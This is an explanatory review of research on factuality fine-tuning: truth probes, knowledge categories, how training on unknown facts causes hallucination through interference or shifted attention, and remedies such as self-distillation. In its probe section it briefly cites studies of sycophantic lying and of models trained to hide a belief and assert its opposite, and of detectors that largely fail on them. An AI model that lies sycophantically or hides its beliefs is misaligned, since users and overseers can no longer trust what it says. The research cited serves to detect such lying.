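# Does factuality fine-tuning change what a language model knows or only what it asserts?

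## What it could mean for training to change what a model knows

Factuality fine-tuning is further training of a language model meant to raise the share of its factual claims that are true. Developers do it because language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. The training often does reduce the number of false statements, but it is harder to establish what it changes inside the model. If a model stops giving the wrong birthplace for a composer, it may have learned the right one, started retrieving the right one it had already stored, or just begun to answer "I don't know" more often. Counting errors alone can't show which of these happened.

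The difference matters in practice. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that lacks a fact needs to be larger or trained on broader text, while a model that holds the fact but fails to retrieve it needs better post-training. A model that has only stopped asserting a falsehood may assert it again under a different prompt.

### From question to answer

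A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "New" has a probability of 0.5 after some question, and "York" has a probability of 0.9 after "New", then "New York" has a probability of 0.45.

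The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Asking the same question a hundred times with random draws yields a range of answers, which reveals much more than a single answer does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that taking the top token each time can even produce a wrong answer when the model gives a right one a higher overall probability.

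The model turns the text into probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Training changes the weights, which are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Whatever the model retains about Paris or insulin is stored in the weights, not in a separate database of facts, and it can affect an answer only through the activations.

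### How developers train for factuality

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or just with more questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for all training after this stage. Post-training turns the base model into a post-trained model, the familiar assistant.

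Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For factuality, the examples are correct answers, sometimes mixed with "I don't know" for questions the base model gets wrong.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Human judges are a doubtful source of labels for factuality because they often reward plausibility over verifiability, as *EvidenceRL* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The same review reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) got better results with an automatic factuality score than with human labels.

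Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own sampled answers and makes those that score well more likely. In the form set out in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), the model draws an answer y to a prompt x, a grader assigns a reward r(x, y), and training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from a reference model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. *Only Say What You Know* compares two rewards for factuality. One is continuous: it rises with the share of claims in the answer that check out, with added terms for detail and relevance so that very short answers do not win. The other is all or nothing, and a single claim that conflicts with retrieved documents forfeits it.

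These methods grade only the model's text and don't specify what should change inside the model. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an answer that leaves out a doubtful date earns as much as one that gives the correct date, so training can reach a high score either way. Some results are weak evidence that models learn to omit doubtful claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a published RL method for 400 steps on a reduced budget. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general prompts, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the level of detail fell. Omitting doubtful claims would produce that pattern, but so would other changes, and the small budget may explain the small gain.

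### Four things that could change

**Stored facts.** Training may add a fact to the weights or damage one already stored there. Calderon and colleagues test for storage by giving a model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact appears, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question placed at that point. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right. A newly stored fact should fail this test before training and pass it afterward. The right answer should also go from rare or absent to common in repeated samples.

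**Recall.** A model can store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked an ordinary question. This seems to be common. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that they encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly recall. (Wikipedia is commonly used as training text, so these models may well store a smaller share of more obscure facts.) If training improves recall, accuracy on plain questions should rise while results on the completion test stay the same. Accuracy should also rise on reworded questions and on reversed ones, such as asking which band first played at a certain club when the original question asked for the club.

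**Internal signals of truth and confidence.** A model's activations differ, on average, between true and false statements, and between answers that are likely to be right and those that are not. Fine-tuning might sharpen these differences, blur them or move them elsewhere in the activations. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, could detect such changes even if the model's answers stayed the same. If a probe fitted before fine-tuning fails afterwards but a newly fitted one works, the signal is still there but has moved. Confidence can also be measured from the model's output, as the probability it assigns to its own answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right.

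Training may change **output selection**, meaning which answer a model states when it could produce several. Output gating determines whether the model states, hedges or withholds a candidate answer. If only gating has changed, the model abstains more and makes fewer false statements, but its accuracy when forced to guess stays the same, and so do probe readings.

The border between recall and selection is not sharp. If the right answer turned up in 30 of 100 samples before training, the model was already recalling it some of the time, so training that makes it the usual answer looks like selection. If it never turned up, recall is the better description of what training changed. For cases in between, the label depends partly on where a researcher sets the threshold.

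### An invented example

Suppose four models are asked, "In which town was the engineer Edda Voss born?" The right answer is Halvik. The engineer, the towns and all the numbers here are invented. The models give identical probabilities before training, and training then changes one thing in each.

| | Tarnby | Corrin | Halvik (right) | "I don't know" | Source passage completed with Halvik, before → after | Probe score for Halvik, before → after |
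|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, before training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | |
| New stored fact | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 5% → 90% | 0.40 → 0.90 |
| Better recall | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 90% → 90% | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Sharper truth signal | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% → 90% | 0.55 → 0.90 |
| Output gating | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 90% → 90% | 0.85 → 0.85 |

A model that stored a new fact during training and a model that became better at recalling a fact it already had give the same answers afterwards. The completion test can distinguish them only if researchers run it before training, because both models pass it afterwards. An experiment that examines only the trained model therefore can't determine which change occurred.

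Output gating cuts false statements from 85% of responses to 28%, which is a large improvement on a benchmark that counts only falsehoods. But it also cuts correct answers from 5% to under 2%, and the three towns still appear in the ratio 12 to 5 to 1. If the model is told that it must name a town, the original distribution returns.

The sharper truth signal does not change the model's answers, but it would matter for monitoring the model with a probe or for later training that uses the signal.

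A handful of wrong answers is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. If a model answers "Halvik" with probability 0.05, that answer will be missing from a set of eight samples about two times in three, but from a set of a hundred less than once in a hundred tries.

A model's activations can favor the right answer even when its output favors a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Yet a probe on the model's activations ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including the right ones.

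### Probes and the truthfulness direction

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs labelled inputs through a model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a much smaller classifier to predict the label from those activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The researcher then tests the classifier on inputs it was not trained on.

For truth, the inputs are plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false counterparts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, build a probe from them with nothing more than two averages. If h(s) is the list of activations for statement s, then

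t = (mean of h(s) over true statements) − (mean of h(s) over false statements)

This t is the truthfulness direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To classify a new statement, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(h · t), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

h · t multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark first centre the data by subtracting the overall mean from every h.

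In a toy example with two numbers per statement, two true statements have activations (2.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), with mean (2, 2), and two false ones have (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with mean (1, 1). Then t = (1, 1), and the overall mean is (1.5, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1.5) becomes (1, 0) after centring, so h · t = 1 and p ≈ 0.73, and the probe classifies it as probably true. Another with (0.5, 0.5) becomes (−1, −1), so h · t = −2 and p ≈ 0.12, and the probe classifies it as probably false. Without centring, this second statement would also get p ≈ 0.73 and be classified as probably true.

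The method works well despite its simplicity. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). The probes then classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the direction does not just separate likely text from unlikely text. In negated sentences, likely text can be false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare base and post-trained models. It also uses causal tracing, which swaps activations between runs to find the ones that affect the answer.

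### What a successful probe leaves open

An accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the property to produce its answers. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from a model well above chance even when the property was random noise with no bearing on the model's task.

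Interventions give better evidence than probe accuracy of whether a model uses a direction. Marks and Tegmark added a truthfulness direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is for true statements. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A direction fitted to the same data by logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that steering a Llama model along a direction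 that separated true from false in every domain they tried made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most directions specific to one domain helped a little.

The other difficulty is that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, such as a statement's wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the characters and words of the statements, with no access to any model, and they reached 0.97–0.99 accuracy on the number comparisons. High probe scores within those datasets are therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Transfer between datasets is much stronger evidence. On the Spanish translations, the wording-only classifier fell to chance (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97.

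That rules out wording, at least in this case, but a probe could still be tracking something subtler than wording instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth probes track coherence or likelihood. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe that classifies single statements may be measuring uncertainty, since a model can recognise an answer as wrong without knowing the right one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect recall of knowledge and not truthfulness, in which case a truth probe would partly detect recall.

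Probes also fail on data unlike what they were trained on. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual and other ordinary truths, then tested them on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The probes did barely better than chance, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and assert the opposite, and every detector based on activations got much worse. A low score may only mean that the probe was too weak or its training data unsuitable. Comparing probe scores before and after fine-tuning is therefore most convincing alongside a wording-only baseline and an intervention.

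### Which sense of "know"

The word "know" has no fixed meaning here, and the choice of meaning can settle the question in advance. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about which to prefer. They consider one extreme reading on which a model knows whatever it outputs. Any training that changed a model's assertions would then change its knowledge by definition. Experiments need an operational definition, one that names a test, and four such definitions are in use.

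The simplest definition, used in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), is that a model knows a fact if it answers the matching question correctly. This is easy to apply, but a model can guess correctly without knowing the fact, or know it and fail because the question is phrased awkwardly. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but answers "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded.

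Under a stricter test, a model must still answer correctly when the question is reworded. Calderon and colleagues require a majority of right answers on each of four questions about a fact, two direct and two reversed. Their test for encoding is deliberately more lenient, and a model passes it by succeeding in one suitable context.

Gekhman and colleagues instead measure the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the model ranks the right answer higher. The ranking can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. For the Volvo bus, two right and four wrong candidates made eight pairs, of which the output probabilities ordered three correctly and the probe all eight. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal ranking gets more pairs right than the output probabilities do.

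The most demanding test is whether the model uses the fact in reasoning. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without also knowing that he lives in Miami. Gekhman and colleagues leave such related facts out of their measure, and Calderon and colleagues' four questions do not cover them either.

These tests give different results for the invented models. Before training, the model that later gains better recall fails to name Halvik in an ordinary answer, but its probe may already rank Halvik first. If so, training taught the model where Edda Voss was born under the first definition, while under the third the model already knew.

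## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning data usually includes some facts that the base model did not learn, since the people or other models who write the example answers may draw on knowledge it lacks. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to hallucinate, even when they are all true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the controlled test that later work builds on.

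### Sorting questions by what the model can answer

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into plain questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and first tested which answers it already knew. They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. On each run they recorded the model's top answer and drew 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then used these answers to sort the question into one of four categories, following a rule they call SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

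| Category | Top answers | Random samples | Example (right answer) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
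| Unknown | never right | none right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

SLiCK tests only whether a model can answer a question, not whether its weights hold the fact. The completion test that Calderon and colleagues use might show that some Unknown facts are encoded. SLiCK does work well as a test of answering, since the models got at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning. The distinction between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is less reliable, because a single right answer in 160 samples moves a question from Unknown to WeaklyKnown, and that answer could be a lucky guess when there are few plausible answers.

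### Slow learning, then more errors

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied only the share of Unknown questions. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every training answer. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had stored before fine-tuning.

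The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three categories). Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model fitted more of the Unknown examples. The drop was larger when Unknown examples made up more of the training data, reaching about 14 points.

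A straight line describes the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) when the model has fitted only the Known half. Fitting the Unknown half as well lowers this by 4.15 points. In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end. The formula's accuracies are therefore about 2.4 points too low, but it closely matches the observed fall of 4.2 points.

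The regression alone can't show whether the harm comes from longer training or from the Unknown examples, because a model that trains for longer also fits more of them. So Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. Long training then did almost no harm. With early stopping, removing the examples made almost no difference, because the model had barely begun to learn them. Either stopping early or filtering out the Unknown examples therefore avoids most of the damage.

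To test whether the facts a model knows best are the safest training data, Gekhman and colleagues trained on one category of facts at a time. Each cell gives accuracy (%) at the early stopping point and then at the end of training.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
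| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall result. It beat fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples by almost ten points on MaybeKnown questions and lost almost nothing on the other questions. The training answers did not help with the test questions, so this gain must come from better recall or selection of facts the model already stored. This finding is relevant to methods that choose training data by what a model already believes.

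Training only on Unknown examples reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. The base model had answered these questions correctly with each of ten different sets of examples in the prompt, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the drop.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model worse at kinds of question that never appeared in training. For example, training on questions like "Where is this place located?" made it worse at questions like "Who founded this company?", by up to 6 points. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers its stored knowledge does not support.

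### Four explanations

That reading belongs to the **guessing-habit** account. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised learning alone is not enough to avoid hallucination. Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every training question, including Unknown ones, where all it can readily learn is to say something plausible.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what that plausible something should be. Suppose a model can't connect unfamiliar questions with their answers. It can still lower its training loss by giving the same probabilities to every unfamiliar question, and the best such "blind guess" is

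P = the one distribution over answers that minimises total loss on the unfamiliar examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the guess that minimizes loss on unfamiliar questions matches how often each answer occurs among them. If half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of those two letters gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over four letters gives ln 4, or about 1.39.

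Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with the answers to unfamiliar training questions split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split. When the unfamiliar training answers were spread evenly across all four letters, its predictions moved towards an even spread instead.

Relabelling the unfamiliar examples in TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, as "I don't know" made the model increasingly give that reply to unfamiliar test questions. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not. RL gave a matching result. A right answer earned a reward of +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. Models guessed when abstaining earned −3 and abstained when it earned 0.

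All this concerns questions that the model can't answer. It doesn't explain why a model would lose answers it had.

The **ignored-name** account does try to explain that. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier word contributes to a prediction. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, analysed a model with a single attention layer. In simplified form, it scores each possible answer as

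score = a × (support from the subject's name) + (1 − a) × (support from the question's wording)

where a is the share of attention on the name. Say a geologist's name gives "geologist" a support of 4, and the words asking for an occupation give "actor" a support of 3, with no other support for either (the numbers are invented). At a = 0.5 the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and the model says "geologist". At a = 0.3 they are 1.2 and 2.1, and it says "actor". The stored association hasn't changed at all. If the name had given a support of 8, "geologist" would still have won, by 2.4 to 2.1, so well-stored facts survive a larger shift of attention.

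Ghosal and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can cause such a shift. When a fact is poorly stored, the name in the question helps little in predicting the training answer and the wording helps more, so the update moves attention to the wording. Every question of that type uses the same wording, so training on a question about one obscure geologist can lower attention to the name in all of them. Training on well-stored facts moves attention back towards names.

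They then tested this on Llama 2 7B with two training sets in which the answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. On new questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the model trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. Both did better than the base model, which scored 20.1%. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to names. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on obscure facts helps less, but not that it makes the model lose old answers.

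In the two remaining accounts, fine-tuning damages the model's stored facts. According to the **capacity** account, new facts push out old ones as the model's storage fills up, so losses should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. According to the **interference** account, learning a new fact disturbs old facts with similar internal representations, so losses should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

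### Separating learning from forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed experiments to distinguish between these accounts. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions held out of training. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

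Held-out accuracy climbed to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Without Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11–12 points lower when trained with Unknown facts than without them.

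Next, the researchers trained only some of the weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and many earlier studies treat it as a main store of facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

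Attention-only training avoids forgetting because the model does not learn the new facts. The model still learned the question format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. In the larger models, however, updating all the attention weights caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one attention matrix per layer to get the same protection.

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. The model first trains for one epoch on known facts only. A frozen copy of this model becomes the "teacher", and training continues on all the data with the loss

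total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ, here 1, is the weight on that distance. The penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions that the new answers don't require. Held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts.

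This result counts against the capacity explanation, because if the model's storage had been full, keeping the old facts should have left less room for new ones. Methods that limit changes to the weights themselves did much worse, ending between 78% and 84% on held-out questions.

The advantage carried over to Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the best held-out accuracy reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by two questions.

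### Invented places and random identifiers

To compare the effect of the number of new facts with the effect of their similarity to old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same in both conditions, and the model learned every new fact in each.

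With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand to a million. Lack of capacity alone can't explain this difference, because a million facts about identifiers also need storing. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, with losses of 38–41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers.

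In two intermediate conditions, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's last-layer activations for invented places and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

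| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues also measured hidden-state drift for held-out places at a middle layer during training. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's activations before training and its activations at a given point in training. It reached about 5% in the first epoch in every condition, which they attribute to the model learning the question format. Drift stayed at about 5% for random identifiers, and for name-like places under self-distillation, but rose to about 11% for name-like places under ordinary training.

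Interference explains all of this naturally, but a guessing habit could explain part of it too. A model might learn to guess only on questions that resemble those it was trained to guess on. "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like Milan, so real cities might never trigger a habit learned on identifiers, while a partly garbled name would sometimes trigger it. The graded losses are therefore strong evidence against a habit that applies equally to all questions, but weaker evidence against one that depends on resemblance to the training questions.

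### Why learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating factual recall as an associative memory, a table of numbers that turns a subject into an answer. Each place x has a key k(x), the list of activations that represents it, and each country y has an output vector u(y). For simplicity, let all of these have length 1. The memory W adds up one term per stored fact:

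W = u(Italy) k(Milan)ᵀ + u(France) k(Lyon)ᵀ + …

where u kᵀ is the table made by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of k. To look up a place, the model multiplies W by its key:

W k(Milan) = u(Italy) × [k(Milan) · k(Milan)] + u(France) × [k(Lyon) · k(Milan)] + …

The first bracket equals 1. The second is the overlap between the keys for Lyon and Milan, which adds a little of "France" to the result. Each country's score is its match with this result, s(y) = u(y) · W k(Milan), and the model names the highest-scoring country.

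Now fine-tune on "Bergadena is in Greece". The training loss is −log p(Greece), where p(y) is the probability the model currently gives country y for Bergadena. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of country y is p(y) − 1 for Greece and p(y) for every other country. Each score depends on W through u(y) and k(Bergadena), so the slope with respect to W is

[ū − u(Greece)] k(Bergadena)ᵀ, where ū = the sum of p(y) u(y) over all countries

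Training moves W against this slope by a step of size η, the learning rate:

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

This has the same form as a stored fact. To find its effect on Milan, multiply it by Milan's key:

change in s(y) for Milan = η × u(y) · [u(Greece) − ū] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The middle factor depends on the answers. The last one, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches Milan.

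This can flip an answer, as in the following invented example. Suppose there are only three countries, with unrelated output vectors, and the model initially assigns Bergadena a probability of 0.5 for Italy, 0.1 for Greece and 0.4 for Spain. The middle factor is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece and −0.5 for Italy. Let η be 0.5 and the overlap 0.7. Milan's score for Greece then rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315, and its score for Italy falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175.

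If Italy led Greece by 0.8 before the update, it now leads by 0.31, and a second update of the same size would make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, each update reduces the lead by only 0.035, so it would take 23 updates to produce the same error.

In practice the new places belong to many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. What remains behaves like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of

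S = the sum of squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new places

Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate rule:

chance of forgetting Milan ≈ g( m ÷ (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is Italy's original lead, d is the number of entries in each key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones, and decrease with the model's original confidence. The last prediction fits another of their results. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions, where the original lead is presumably smaller, and by about 13 on HighlyKnown ones.

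The derivation also suggests why self-distillation works better than limiting weight changes. The size of ΔW is the same whether or not Bergadena's key resembles Milan's, so a penalty on that size can't distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in output probabilities, so it acts on the scores where the interference appears. In another test, applying this penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

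However, the rule does not fit the measured similarities. At a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000 because no overlap is larger than 1. The rule therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

Raw similarity in the last layer therefore can't be the overlap that matters. Perhaps much of that 0.45 comes from features common to all places, whose effects cancel because the invented places are spread evenly across countries. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the drift measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues offer the account as qualitative, and it is best taken as a good explanation of why resemblance should matter, though the quantities still need to be worked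 out.

### Attention or stored facts?

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, give evidence that the damage is in the feed-forward layers. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention showed the same collapse. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

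Zucchet and colleagues saw most of the damage before the models had learned much about the new people, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments the damage to Qwen grew as it learned the new facts. Interference is compatible with both patterns, because an update can disturb old answers before the model has learned the new one. But this also means that the number of new facts learned is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

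Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on new facts shifts a model's attention. They first trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on facts about some invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about others. When the fine-tuning questions about one kind of fact, such as university degrees, contained only new information, the model's accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and its attention to people's names also fell. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors on that kind of fact and on real-world questions.

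They also found that errors spread through shared wording. After training on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 6.7% on a differently worded task with the same meaning and by 16.6% on a similarly worded task with a different meaning. We would expect this if the ignored-name account is right, since the shift of attention is tied to the words of the question. Shared wording may also explain some of the spread to new kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues observed. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment can't address that spread because it used all its invented places in one question about countries.

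These findings are probably compatible. Attention patterns depend on the activations that reach them, so they can change even when the attention weights are frozen. Kaplan and colleagues got the full loss by training only feed-forward weights, so attention weights don't need to change in that setting. But half of their training examples were well-known facts, and Ghosal and colleagues' proof implies that such examples shift attention back towards names. Dang and colleagues removed those examples for one kind of fact. Both mechanisms probably operate, with the mixture of training data affecting which one does more harm.

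### What happened to the lost answers

Output gating can't fully explain the main experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues, because the model's answer to a question changed from right to wrong. A gate that only controls whether the model states, hedges or withholds an answer could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Something before the gating step must have changed, either the stored fact or the model's ability to retrieve it over competing answers.

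It is hard to say whether fine-tuning on unknown facts erases what the model already knew or only impairs its recall. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations and leave the question open. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may damage recall while the fact survives. In one of their results, training only on HighlyKnown questions reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16% to below 5%, which shows that recall can suffer without any new facts.

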